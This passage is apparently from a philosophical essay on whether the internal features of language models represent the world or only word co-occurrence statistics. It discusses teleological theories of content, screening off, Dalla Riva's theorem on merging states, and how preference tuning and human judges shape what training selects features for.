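But Williams doesn't fully accept the text-only view, because the task of a whole network doesn't determine what each of its parts is for. He describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on how language models answer questions about capitals. At certain layers, the model adds a particular vector to its activations, and its answer changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed other countries, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu".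 The intervention often raised the right city's ranking without making it the top answer, and it had no effect in 37% of cases. Still, it shows that later computation uses a relation between countries and capitals inside the network.

Outside the network, this relation could correspond either to the real relation between countries and their seats of government or to the pattern in which the names of countries and capitals occur together. Williams thinks a pre-trained model might pair the words directly, or it might first work out the real capital and then adjust the answer to the writer, for instance by favoring a wrong answer when the passage is in the voice of someone who is bad at geography. In the second kind of model, a feature's job could be to match the facts even though the job of the network as a whole is to predict words. He proposes to find out which way a model works by altering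 its activations and measuring the effect on its predictions.

The same ambiguity affects other apparent evidence that language models represent the world. Abdou and colleagues (2021), whose study Williams also discusses, gave language models prompts containing colour words and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours produced similar activations, to a modest but statistically significant degree. But the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" also reflects how the colours look. If the model relies on the pattern of word use, its activations may match the colours only because that pattern does. In Sober's terms, there would be selection for matching the word use, and selection of a feature that also matches the colours.

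### Co-occurrence and contact with the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, draws the conclusion that Williams leaves open. It argues that language models have trouble meeting the requirement about selection history in teleological theories of content. It concludes that the activations and features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (how words occur together), and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs. The paper also argues that understanding something about the world doesn't require representations directed at the world, so it doesn't infer that such models lack understanding.

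In the bridge example, the feature that combines two reports determines the probability of a third "open" exactly, as 0.89, 0.5 or 0.11, but matches the state of the bridge at most 99% of the time. If a feature represented whatever it varied with most reliably, this one would represent the statistics, but teleological theories reject that rule. For Millikan, the frog's state represents food because food made the state useful, even though the state varies more reliably with dark specks. To show that features represent co-occurrence statistics, one has to show that the statistics, and nothing beyond them, made the features useful.

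Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, tries to show this by comparing what selects frogs with what selects language models. He is responding to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in which Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have internal states that are about the world. He accepts that gradient descent is a genuine kind of selection, but asks what it selects *against*, meaning the standard a state must meet to survive. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so its states must meet a standard set by the world, whereas a language model's states must meet a standard of linguistic adequacy. According to Cojocariu, teleological theories were convincing because they dealt with frogs, bees and bacteria, where the thing represented and the thing that did the selecting belonged to the same world. He considers language models the first systems in which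 they do not.

He also objects that facts about the world are part of a model's "causal ancestry" but lack "causal coupling" to it. When a fly leaves the frog's field of view, the detector stops firing, so the fly controls the detector from moment to moment. Real fires are among the remote causes of a model's weights, since people who had seen fires wrote about them, but no fire is present when the model processes the word "fire".

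This objection proves too much. Most people who know that Warsaw is the capital of Poland learned it from other people's words, and they have no direct contact with the Polish government when they think about it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) makes the same point in reply to worries about causal links. A model's contact with the world always passes through earlier uses of language, but so does much of our own contact with the things we talk about. The paper says the real difficulty is whether a model's functions can involve the world at all. Cojocariu would answer that people first learn what words refer to by meeting things, and his own theory of grounding requires such encounters. But that is a claim about what gives words meaning. Even if meaning requires encounters, a feature might have been selected for tracking Warsaw.

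Cojocariu also imagines settlers who bring an Earth-trained language model to Mars. The settlers soon associate "outside" with a deadly vacuum instead of fresh air, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for some air. Its associations will change only after settlers write new text and engineers train a model on it. He concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world and not with the world itself.

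The story as told doesn't establish this, because the model has stopped learning, and any system that has stopped learning will carry old habits into a new place. A frog in a tank full of dark pellets keeps snapping at them, but we don't infer that its detector never tracked flies. On teleological theories, a feature's function depends on the conditions under which it was selected, so the model's features could have the function of tracking conditions on Earth and now misrepresent Mars.

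The comparison works better if selection continues after the move. If frogs bred in the tank for many generations, those that snapped at pellets would starve, and the population would change or die out. Engineers on Mars could train a thousand new models on the old corpus, and the thin air outside would not affect any of them. Mars would start to affect the models only once the settlers wrote about it and that text was used in training. This adds a contrast with animals to the invariance argument.

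### Screening off

The invariance argument needed a further premise to get from "the same network could have formed without the fact" to "training did not select for tracking the fact". One candidate is the idea that a nearer cause takes the credit from a more distant one. Philosophers of science have a precise notion for this. A *screens off* B from C if, once A is given, B makes no further difference to the probability of C:

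P(C | A and B) = P(C | A)

The corpus screens off the world from the trained network, in the sense that the bridges make no difference to any weight once the corpus, the settings and the seed are fixed.

The philosopher of biology Robert Brandon used screening off to argue that natural selection acts directly on an organism's phenotype (its body and behaviour) and only indirectly on its genes. If two animals have the same phenotype in the same environment, a difference in their genes won't change their chances of reproducing. Brandon also suggested that a cause that screens off another gives a better explanation. Sober criticized these uses of screening off in 1992.

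Screening off gives the wrong results as a test of what selection was *for*. In a simple causal chain with no side routes, each link screens off all the earlier ones. The heart's pumping helps an animal survive by delivering oxygen to its tissues. Given that the tissues get oxygen this way, the pumping makes no further difference to survival, so oxygen delivery screens it off. If selection were always for the nearer cause, hearts would not have been selected for pumping blood, which is the standard example of selection for a trait. By the same rule, the frog's detector could have been selected only for its links to the light pattern on the retina and the nutrients the frog absorbs, not for its link to flies. The light pattern screens off the fly from the snap of the tongue, and the nutrients screen off the fly from the frog's later offspring.

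So defenders of the text-only view can't rely on screening off alone. It would give them their conclusion about networks only because it gives the same kind of conclusion about every case of selection.

Their better reply is that text screens off the world from a network's success, while the light on a frog's retina doesn't screen off food from the frog's success. Suppose someone replaces all the flies around a pond with inedible pellets that look and move exactly like flies. The frogs' eyes receive the same light and their tongues make the same movements, but the frogs starve. Now suppose someone changes which bridges are open but leaves every report unchanged. The network receives the same tokens, makes the same predictions and gets the same loss, because the loss depends only on the predictions and the tokens.

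I think this is the strongest point in favour of the text-only view, because it rests on how each kind of selection works, not on a general preference for nearer causes. It also corrects a careless version of the view. When the network predicts the third report, it has read only the first two, so those correspond to the light on the retina, and the third corresponds to the food. The first two reports do not screen off the bridge from the third. If the reporters are accurate and the first two have said "open", the third will say "open" with probability 0.9 if the bridge is open and 0.1 if it is closed. By analogy with the frog, training selected the feature for anticipating words the network had not yet read, and responding to the words it had already read was only the means.

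The analogy fails at the next step. The fly that causes the dark speck on the frog's retina also feeds the frog. In the bridge example, these two roles belong to different things, because the bridge causes all three reports but only the third report enters the loss. The frog case therefore can't show which matters when the roles are separate, the thing that determines success or the thing that makes the cue a guide to success. The text-only view depends on the answer being the thing that determines success, which in the bridge example is the third report.

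## The view that features are selected for tracking the world

In a paper first posted in April 2023 and since revised, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training can select features because they track whatever makes earlier words predictive of later ones, such as the state of the bridge in the bridge example. They accept that a language model's *proximate function* is to predict the next token, and that the tokens alone determine whether it has succeeded. But they argue that a model can also have *ultimate functions*, broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a real situation accurately. On this view, a model can track the world by being sensitive to patterns of words.

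Defenders of this view, like other defenders of teleological theories, require a state to carry information about something in the world and to have been selected for doing so. The first condition is easy to meet, since text links the model to the world indirectly. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, traces that link through human practice and language to a model's weights. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* adds evidence from probing, in which researchers recover information about the world from a model's activations. But a state can carry information as a by-product, without having been selected for it, so the dispute is about the second condition.

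### Why the reports agree

For the present question, an ultimate function has to be an effect that explains why training kept a feature, and an engineer's purpose doesn't explain that. "Goal" could still mean what the engineers want from the model in other contexts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière compare models with other artefacts, whose makers choose among possible designs.

Tracking the bridge can be such an effect. After two reports of "open" from accurate reporters, the bridge is open with probability 0.988. An open bridge produces a third "open" with probability 0.9, and a closed bridge produces one with probability 0.1. The probability of a third "open" is therefore

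0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

The trained network arrives at this figure, and both terms of the sum depend on the state of the bridge. If the feature matched the bridge less well, it would predict the report less well. The feature predicts the report by matching the bridge, much as the heart delivers oxygen by pumping.

The invariance argument was that the same corpus produces the same network even if the reporters were only repeating rumours. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they think functions depend on history and not on weights. They imagine two models with the same weights. One had pre-training and then preference tuning, while the other had only pre-training and reached those weights by chance. In their view, any state that got its function from the tuning in the first model lacks that function in the second. If identical networks can differ in function, then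 the feature can have the function of tracking bridges if the reporters looked at bridges, and of tracking rumours if they only repeated rumours.

That is a good answer to anyone who infers from the invariance that the bridges played no part, but it doesn't refute the claim that the loss depends only on tokens. The appeal to ultimate functions addresses why the text has the regularities that make a feature useful, and a defender of the text-only view can object that this is a different question from what the loss depends on.

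Snowshoe hares face the same arrangement of causes. They turn white in autumn in response to shortening days. The white coat hides them if there is snow, and day length is a guide to snow because both depend on the season. The season corresponds to the bridge, and the snow to the third report. When the snow comes late, a hare that has tracked the season correctly can still be white on brown ground, where predators find it. This favours the text-only view of what counts as success, because the hare's safety depends on matching the snow. But hares match the snow by tracking the season, and a hare that tracked the season badly would be conspicuous more often. Hares can therefore be selected both for matching the snow and for tracking the season, so the text-only view needs a further argument for the word "only".

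One problem with this answer is that whether a feature has the function of tracking bridges would depend on what the reporters did years ago, which nobody could find out by examining the network. Another is that features in a single model would have different kinds of functions, some for tracking the world and others for tracking whatever the model's sources had made up.

### Many descriptions of few states

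Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from efficiency that a network will learn features that track hidden causes rather than store a great many phrases. There are vastly more ways to describe states of the world than there are states. They claim that a network therefore needs fewer parameters to work out which state a passage describes, and predict from that, than to memorize sequences of words. They also claim that the saving grows with the ratio of descriptions to states, and that this creates a strong selection pressure for features that track these latent variables.

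To estimate the saving roughly, suppose there are 100 states, each with 1,000 descriptions, and 50 kinds of sentence whose ending depends on the state. A table pairing every description with every kind of sentence needs 100 × 1,000 × 50 = 5,000,000 entries. A network that first maps each description to a state, and then maps each state and kind of sentence to an ending, needs 100,000 entries for the first step and 5,000 for the second.

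By the same count, having many descriptions isn't enough to make the two-step method smaller than the full table. If each state affected only one kind of sentence, the full table would have 100,000 entries and the two-step method would need 100,100. The saving comes from using the same state in many predictions. The fact that Warsaw is the capital probably gives such a saving, since it affects sentences about embassies, parliament and train journeys, while a fact that affects only one stock phrase would not. A network could save more by finding a general rule that recognizes descriptions without listing them.

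Coelho Mollo and Millière connect this with data compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file. They cite a 2024 result by Delétang and colleagues that minimizing the loss is mathematically equivalent to minimizing the compressed size. They add that when a structured part of the world generated the text, the most efficient compression follows the causal structure that produced the text.

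But text has many causes, and efficiency favours tracking some of them over others. Suppose the reporters all repeat one rumour about each bridge, and the rumour is right 90% of the time. Once we know the rumour, neither the other reports nor the state of the bridge helps us predict a report, so the rumour is the variable to infer. When the first two reports agree, the feature that combines them still matches the rumour 99% of the time, but matches the bridge only 89% of the time. Efficiency favours tracking whatever makes the reports agree, which is the bridge if the reporters inspected it separately and the rumour if they copied one another.

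The argument therefore supports selection for latent variables of the text. It supports selection for a distal state only where that state is itself the variable that writers have in common. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce world-involving functions only in limited domains. Their main example is a small transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, which has fixed rules and a definite set of possible positions. Even where an efficient solution exists, gradient descent may not find it, because networks can be strongly biased toward cues that are easy to extract.

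### The cost of merging two states

Dalla Riva's theorem quantifies the pressure towards latent variables by giving the exact amount that the lowest possible loss rises when a code merges states with different next-token probabilities. For example, a street might be in one of three equally likely states: rain has fallen on it, a truck has washed it, or neither has happened. After the words "The street is", the next token is "wet" with probability 0.9 after rain or washing and 0.1 after neither, and otherwise it is "dry". A model receives a code for the state and makes the best prediction that the code allows. The losses below are in bits, and one bit equals 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used so far.

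| States that share a code | Penalty (bits) | Lowest possible loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.47 |
| rain and washing | 0 | 0.47 |
| washing and neither | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| all three | 0.48 | 0.95 |

The 0.47 bits are the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the state. If washing and neither share a code, the best prediction for that code is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty instead of 0.469. The merged code applies in two thirds of cases, so the penalty is ⅔ × 0.531 ≈ 0.354 bits. In general, for each context,

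penalty = Σ P(code) × [uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions]

where the sum runs over the codes, and the total penalty is the average over training contexts. The quantity in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far several probability distributions differ.

Merging rain with washing doesn't increase the loss on "The street is", because the text continues the same way after both. Suppose the corpus also has passages that begin "People were carrying". In these, the next token is "umbrellas" with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise, so merging rain with washing increases the loss by 0.354 bits. If these passages make up 1% of the contexts, the average increase is about 0.0035 bits per prediction.

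A gain that small may not be enough to keep the distinction. Dalla Riva considers an objective that adds a penalty of β for each bit of complexity in the code. Within a group of two equally likely states, telling them apart adds one bit of complexity, so it improves the objective only if the average gain within the group exceeds β. The gain is about 0.53 bits for distinguishing a washed street from a dry one, and 0.0053 bits for distinguishing rain from washing. With β at 0.01, the best code keeps the first distinction and drops the second. Dalla Riva uses this objective to model a preference for simplicity and doesn't claim that gradient descent minimizes it.

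He calls two states *linguistically equivalent* if the next-token probabilities are the same under both in every possible context. Rain and washing are not linguistically equivalent, because the passages about umbrellas separate them, even though a particular corpus might contain none. No training text can penalize a model for merging two linguistically equivalent states, but some choice of training contexts can penalize it for merging any other pair. The earlier example, in which the Polish government moves to Kraków while everyone keeps writing exactly as before, gives two linguistically equivalent states that a visitor could still tell apart by looking.

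Dalla Riva checked the theory with very small transformers and translations of three books. In calculations with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, the number of language groups that a code with no complexity penalty had to keep apart rose from one to two, three and then five as he widened the set of prediction tasks. The excess loss matched the formula exactly, as it must if the theorem is correct. When he raised the complexity penalty, languages merged in the order given by the threshold rule, without exception for Dante's *Commedia* and with one deviation for the *Manifesto*. He also trained models on English, French and German and tested them on other languages. Loss and disagreement among the models were both higher on Italian and Finnish, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script.

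The theorem concerns the optimum and not what gradient descent reaches, but Dalla Riva also proves that, with enough data, a near-optimal loss guarantees a code that keeps the right states apart. The data required can grow with the number of possible groupings, which is about 5.2 × 10¹³ for 20 states, so he regards the guarantee as mainly conceptual.

A further limit, which matters more for features, is that his "code" describes only behaviour. He pairs each world state with a text that gives evidence of it, and counts two states as merged if the model makes the same predictions after either text in almost every training context. A model can distinguish rain from washing by inferring what happened or by reacting to a single word, and it avoids the penalty either way. The pairing also assumes a link between world and text that fails when reporters repeat rumours.

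Defenders of world-tracking can still point out that the best predictor has to preserve every difference in the world that shows up in the training contexts, and that ignoring any of them increases loss. Defenders of the text-only view can point out that the size of this increase depends only on next-token probabilities. Representing a flood would reduce loss by the same amount as representing a spilled drink if both changed the same tokens equally often, and representing a difference that never affected the text would not reduce loss at all, however important the difference was. The theorem supports both claims because it measures how much a distinction in the world helps predict text. It doesn't settle whether training selects *for* distinctions that help in this way.

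### Instructions in the prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest another way a pre-trained model might acquire a task about the world. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), prompts paired colour words with coordinates in a standard colour system, and the model had to supply coordinates for further words, such as "cyan". Whether an answer is right depends on the colour the word names. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that the examples set a temporary objective, and that the network's processing then favours activity that meets it.

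This doesn't help explain why training kept a feature, because a prompt changes no weights. Dalla Riva proves that a prompt can bring out a distinction a model can already make with its fixed weights, but can't add a new one. Whatever lets the model connect "cyan" with the right coordinates was there before the examples, and must have come from pre-training or post-training.

### Tuning for factual accuracy

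Post-training gives Coelho Mollo and Millière a stronger case. In the form called preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to predict these judgements and then trains the language model to score well with it. Another, direct preference optimization, skips the separate model. Its loss for one pair of answers is

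loss = −log σ( b · [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

Here A is the answer the judge preferred and B is the one the judge rejected. The language model gives them the probabilities π(A) and π(B), and before tuning it gave them π₀(A) and π₀(B). b is a positive constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as tuning makes A more probable relative to B.

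Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine engineers who use this method with judges who rank answers only by truthfulness. Tuning then strengthens whatever internal states help the model give true answers. They conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts, since success now depends on whether the answer fits the world. In their view, a model with such states can still make many mistakes. They think judging answers by helpfulness or harmlessness also makes success depend on the world, though less directly, because a plan that reads well may not work.

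In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod objects that it would be odd for a "relatively marginal procedure" to determine whether a model's states are about the world, since models owe most of their impressive abilities to pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has nothing to do with whether its states are about anything. Simple animals have states that are about food or predators, while a far more capable system might have no states that are about anything.

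The reply is partly right, but the function still has to belong to particular features. Suppose pre-training built a feature that helps the model name capitals, and tuning neither changed nor preserved it. Tuning would then be no part of why the feature exists, so it couldn't be the source of the feature's function. Tuning is a more plausible source if it connected the feature to new outputs or stopped it from fading.

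Dalla Riva's work suggests that a small amount of post-training can make a real difference of this kind. He notes that some important distinctions, such as whether a proof is valid or a program correct, may leave only weak traces in next-token statistics. If a share α of the training tasks comes from post-training, the separation between two states is

separation = (1 − α) × separation in pre-training + α × separation in post-training

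Suppose a distinction has a separation of 0.001 in pre-training and 0.2 in post-training, and a model needs 0.01 to resolve it. A share of about 4.5% is enough. (The formula treats the two kinds of task as mixed together, whereas in practice post-training comes afterwards and can also damage what a model learned earlier.)

He tested the idea on program code in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets. In one experiment, some training passages ended with a token that stated whether the brackets balanced. As the share of these passages rose from none to all, the model's loss on that token fell from 25.6 to 0.19. In the other experiment, no passage carried a label, and he varied only how much of the training code kept its brackets. He then measured how much more probable the model rated correct code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 when none of the training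 code kept its brackets, 0.46 when a tenth did, and 0.78 when all of it did, so most of the effect came from the first tenth. Because bracket balance is a property of the text, the experiments show how extra training can sharpen a distinction, but not whether it can make a feature track the world.

Dalla Riva reserves the term "selection" for what happens between models. He regards gradient descent within one training run as development, like the growth of an organism, while laboratories select among whole models when they copy some, build on them, and abandon others. In the unlabelled bracket experiment, he let a simulated population of training recipes reproduce according to their models' test results. The average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. If laboratories keep the models that answer factual questions correctly, they select for accuracy, whatever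 loss each model was trained on. But they select whole models for their answers, so explaining why a feature survived inside one of them still requires an account of that model's training.

### What the judges believe

The formula for preference tuning contains probabilities and a judge's choice. Like the pre-training loss, it doesn't include facts about the world, such as the location of the Polish government. Such a fact can affect an update only by affecting which answer the judge preferred, and judges prefer answers they believe are true.

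This fits the conclusion of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that fine-tuning redirects features towards human beliefs, which people express in text and in their annotations of a model's outputs. Cojocariu similarly holds that a model's connection with the world derives from human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that the people who write the training data and rate the answers can easily distort the truths they pass on to a model.

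Sober's two-part test seems to support the human-beliefs view. The answer that the judge believes wins the comparison, whether or not it is true. A frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food from its mistake, but a model that repeats a judge's mistake gets the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière's point that a function allows for failure doesn't cover this case, because the false answer succeeded by the standard that training applied.

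Still, adding judges lets facts that are missing from the corpus influence training. Suppose the Polish government moves to Kraków, and a laboratory trains a model on a corpus from before the move. Pre-training rewards "Warsaw" as the name of the capital. Judges who read the news will prefer "Kraków", and tuning will push the model towards that answer. Two worlds with the same corpus but different facts can therefore produce different networks, which was impossible with pre-training alone. The invariance argument now holds only if both the corpus and the judgements stay the same. Judges can also check answers against a map, a register or a bridge that no writer in the corpus described.

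Training a sniffer dog has a similar structure. The handler rewards the dog for signalling a parcel that the handler believes contains drugs. If the handler is wrong, he rewards the wrong signal, but we don't usually conclude that the dog has learned to detect the handler's beliefs. The dog can smell the drugs, whereas it could learn to follow the beliefs only if something revealed them, such as the handler's posture.

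The same applies to language models. Suppose judges compare answers to 1,000 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and they are wrong about 100 of them. If their mistakes are unpredictable slips, a feature that tracks the truth agrees with 900 judgements, and no feature can reliably do better without memorizing individual judgements. Replacing it with a feature that tracks belief would therefore not improve agreement with the judges. But if the 100 mistakes are common misconceptions, the corpus will often repeat them, and a network can learn to recognize what people commonly believe. A feature that tracks common belief agrees with all 1,000 judgements, and the updates on those 100 questions favour it over a feature that tracks the truth.

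The judge is a proximal link, as the token was, but that alone doesn't decide what tuning selects for. The human-beliefs view is strongest where judges share misconceptions that text also reveals. Where judges check answers independently and err at random, tuning selects for matching their judgements by selecting for tracking the facts, as in the case of the reporters who looked at the bridges themselves.

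Giving a model pictures as well as text wouldn't remove the link. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. Its images are photographs of real scenes, but training rewards it for pairing each image with its original caption. They therefore doubt that this training gives CLIP's internal states functions that involve the world. Changing how success is decided would do more. Engineers could score weather forecasts with a rain gauge, or run a model's program and see whether it passes a set of tests. The score would then depend on the gauge or the tests rather than on what a judge believed about that particular forecast or program. But if the gauge stuck or the tests missed a bug, a network that could predict the failure would be rewarded for doing so.

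## The view that selection history gives no single answer

The text-only view and the world-tracking view both assume there is a single fact about what training selected a feature for. Several philosophers have doubted this about natural selection, for reasons different enough that answering one may not answer the others. Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini think there is no such fact when two properties always occur together. The philosophers Goode and Griffiths think there are several, each suited to a different kind of explanation. Others object to the notion of "selection for", either because they see no principled way to say which properties contribute to fitness or because they think natural selection isn't a cause.

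### Properties that always occur together

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini consider a population in which exactly the same animals pump blood and make thumping noises. They argue that selection for the pumping but not the noise is impossible in this population, not just impossible to detect.

Sober reconstructs the argument as follows. If there was selection for pumping alone, then certain counterfactuals must be true, for example that pumping would have spread without the noise. Only two things could make them true: an agent who chose animals with pumping in mind, or laws about which traits selection favours. But natural selection has no mind, and there are no such laws. (Fodor later denied that the book says this. Its main thesis, he said, was that there can be no *theory* of selection for.)

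Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that scientists can separate causes from correlates in other cases. Someone who gets tipsy on scotch with ice can try scotch without ice, then iced water without scotch. Sober thinks this concession settles the matter. On his causal definition, selection for pumping means that pumping helped animals to reproduce, and experimenters can test that in the same way. The experimenters have minds, but they are discovering how a mindless process works.

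He also rejects the premise about laws. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini doubt that there are laws of selection, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances. He replies that a law can take circumstances into account, as the laws of gravity do when the pull on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else.

Sober's example is Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose 60 males and 40 females have 120 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has two offspring and the average female has three. If mating is random and raising a son takes the same resources as raising a daughter, parents who produce daughters will have more grandchildren. If the numbers of males and females were reversed, parents who produce sons would have more. The model therefore supports counterfactuals about populations that never existed.

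Gradient descent follows a simpler generalization, since each step changes a feature's outgoing weight by η·a·e (learning rate times activity times error). We can use this rule to work out what would have happened to the weight if the feature had not covaried with the error. Fodor conceded, in an article that Sober answered in 2008, that the structure of a sorting machine can ground counterfactuals of this kind without any law of selection. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature couldn't do the same, and in training the mechanism is a program that engineers can read.

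Trained networks also provide a direct counterexample. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the networks' answers depended on the handwritten digit and not at all on the vehicle that always accompanied it. Gradient descent therefore favoured one of two properties that always occurred together, even though it has no mind.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user. A prospector panning for gold wants the largest pieces, while a cook sifting flour wants the smallest. Sober agrees that someone has to say which end of the toy counts as winning, but either way the toy sorts by size, not colour. Engineers similarly decide that training should lower the loss, but their decision doesn't make every correlate of a low loss a cause of it.

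### Successive links of one causal chain

Experiments like the one with the scotch give a different kind of result when one candidate causes the other. Scotch doesn't cause ice, but an open bridge causes accurate reporters to write "open".

Consider the feature that combines the first two reports about a bridge, and let its activity a be +1 after two reports of "open", −1 after two of "closed", and 0 after one of each. At the start of training, the network gives each word a probability of 0.5. The error e on the token "open" is therefore +0.5 when the third report is "open" and −0.5 when it is "closed". The average change in the feature's outgoing weight is η times the average of a·e. With accurate reporters, this average has two factors:

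average of a·e = 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

The first factor is the feature's average activity when the bridge is open, and it measures how well the feature tracks the bridge. The second is the average error when the bridge is open, and it measures how well the third report tracks the bridge. When the bridge is closed, these averages are −0.8 and −0.4. The factors multiply because the reporters make their mistakes independently.

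If the first two reporters wear blindfolds and have to guess, the first factor drops to zero and, on average, the weight doesn't grow. If only the third reporter wears one, the second factor drops to zero, with the same result. So in a world with accurate reporters, whether training keeps the feature depends on how well it tracks the bridge. It also depends on how well the feature predicts the third report, since 0.32 is the feature's covariation with the error on that report. If we adapt Sober's definition to training, there is selection both for tracking the bridge and for predicting the report.

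These experiments don't isolate the candidates the way leaving out the ice isolates the scotch. Blindfolding the first two reporters stops the feature from tracking either the bridge or the third report. Blindfolding the third leaves the feature's match with the bridge intact, but the feature still gains no weight. This doesn't show that the bridge is as irrelevant as the ice, because breaking a later link in a causal chain stops the earlier links from having their effect. A bulletproof vest could have saved the victim of a shooting, but pulling the trigger still played a part in the death.

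Sober's reply therefore carries over in part. It answers the claim that there is no fact about what selection was for, but when the candidates are links in a causal chain, it can leave us with two such facts. Getting a single answer requires a further rule for choosing among the links, which the definition of selection for doesn't contain.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober discuss a related difficulty in theories that define what a state represents in terms of probabilities and causes. They separate two problems. The disjunction problem is to explain why a state means "cat" and not "cat or crumpled paper". The distality problem, which came up with the magnetic bacteria, is to choose between near and far causes. They examined 8 basic theories and 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both. Because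 these theories don't appeal to selection history, the result can't be applied directly to teleological ones, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that handles one problem will also handle the other.

### Explanations at different levels

Goode and Griffiths argued for accepting several answers in a 1995 paper. They were criticizing philosophers who used Sober's counterfactuals to decide what the frog's state represents. According to Artiga, they first tried to reduce this reasoning to absurdity. Some philosophers say that the state represents food and not flies, because frogs would have evolved to catch something else if flies hadn't been food. But if food hadn't increased the frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. By the same reasoning, the state represents "something that increases fitness", and so does every other representation that natural selection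 has produced, which is absurd.

The same reasoning is also a problem for the text-only view. On that view, training selects for predicting tokens and not for tracking bridges, because a feature that tracked bridges without helping prediction wouldn't survive. But if predicting tokens hadn't lowered the loss, training would have kept features that did something else. By this reasoning, every feature in every network would have been selected only for lowering the loss, and predicting tokens would be only a means to that.

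Goode and Griffiths identified the mistake using the example of a polar bear's coat, which is warm and heavy because it is thick. Selection wouldn't have favoured a heavy coat that wasn't warm, but it would still have favoured a warm coat that wasn't heavy. So there was selection for warmth, and only selection of heaviness. But this test gives a different result when warmth is compared with increased fitness. A warm coat that didn't increase fitness wouldn't have spread, while a coat that increased fitness in some other way would have, which seems to show that there was no selection for warmth. Goode and Griffiths conclude that the test works only between competing properties. Warmth and increased fitness don't compete, because the coat increases fitness by being warm.

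They model this on the relation between being red and being coloured. A toy that lets through only balls that reflect red light selects for colour as opposed to size, and it also selects for redness. We don't have to choose between these descriptions, because the general one supplements the specific one.

Goode and Griffiths treat the frog the same way. Population geneticists can say that it detects things that increase fitness, ecologists that it detects flies, and neuroanatomists that it detects dark moving dots. They call this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one". Descriptions of a network's features could also vary with the describer's purpose. An engineer who uses a model to compress files could describe the bridge feature by the tokens it predicts, while a driver who asks the model for directions would care whether it tracks the bridges.

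Artiga replies that the comparison with colour doesn't fit. A ball can't be red without being coloured, so one of the two counterfactuals in Sober's test makes no sense. But a coat can be warm without increasing fitness, as presumably happens in a hot climate. Something can also be a fly without being food, or a dark moving speck without being a fly. These are different properties, so a difference of levels can't be what stops us from applying the test to them.

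Token statistics and distal states are also different properties. Reporters who only repeat rumours can produce the same tokens as reporters who look at the bridges, and the Polish government could move to Kraków while everyone kept writing "Warsaw". Pluralism about networks would fail if it depended on text and world being related as red is to coloured.

One pair of properties in pre-training does pass Artiga's test for a difference of levels, or something even stricter. By the definition of the loss, the network can't give the actual next token a higher probability without lowering the loss on it, or the other way round. This gives the text-only view an answer to the argument about lowering the loss, because no possible case separates the two properties. (The answer works only for this particular loss. If "loss" means whatever number engineers choose to reduce, prediction and loss can come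 apart, as they do in some forms of post-training.)

However, there can be selection for two properties even if one sometimes occurs without the other. Snow can come late in the season, but there can still be selection both for hares that match the snow and for hares that track the season. Artiga himself thinks that all the candidates in the frog's case were causes of its success. A pluralist can therefore answer his criticism by appealing to the number of causes in a feature's history instead of to levels of explanation. The bridge feature is an example, since it predicts the third report by tracking the bridge, and training responds both to how well it tracks the bridge and to how well it predicts the report.

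### Doubts about selection for itself

So far, the pluralist has accepted that there are facts about which properties contribute to success. In *The natures of selection*, Lewens argues that there is no good principled way to decide which features of a population count as contributors to fitness, and concludes that any account of the nature of selection is arbitrary.

Fisher's model illustrates the difficulty. Parents who produce daughters do well when most of the population is male. We could say that the surplus of males contributes to these parents' fitness, or we could treat it as part of their surroundings and say that only the tendency to produce daughters contributes.

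A feature's value similarly depends on the network's other features. If the network has no other relevant information, the bridge feature lowers the average loss on the third report by about 0.28. If another feature already carries the true state of the bridge, the bridge feature doesn't lower the loss at all, because the first two reports add no information about the third once the state is known. We could credit the 0.28 to the feature alone, or to the feature together with the absence of a better one.

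This makes some descriptions of selection a matter of choice, but the comparisons don't depend on which description we choose. The feature lowers the loss by 0.28 in the first network and by 0 in the second. An actual training run also narrows the choice of surroundings, because the network has a particular set of other features at each step.

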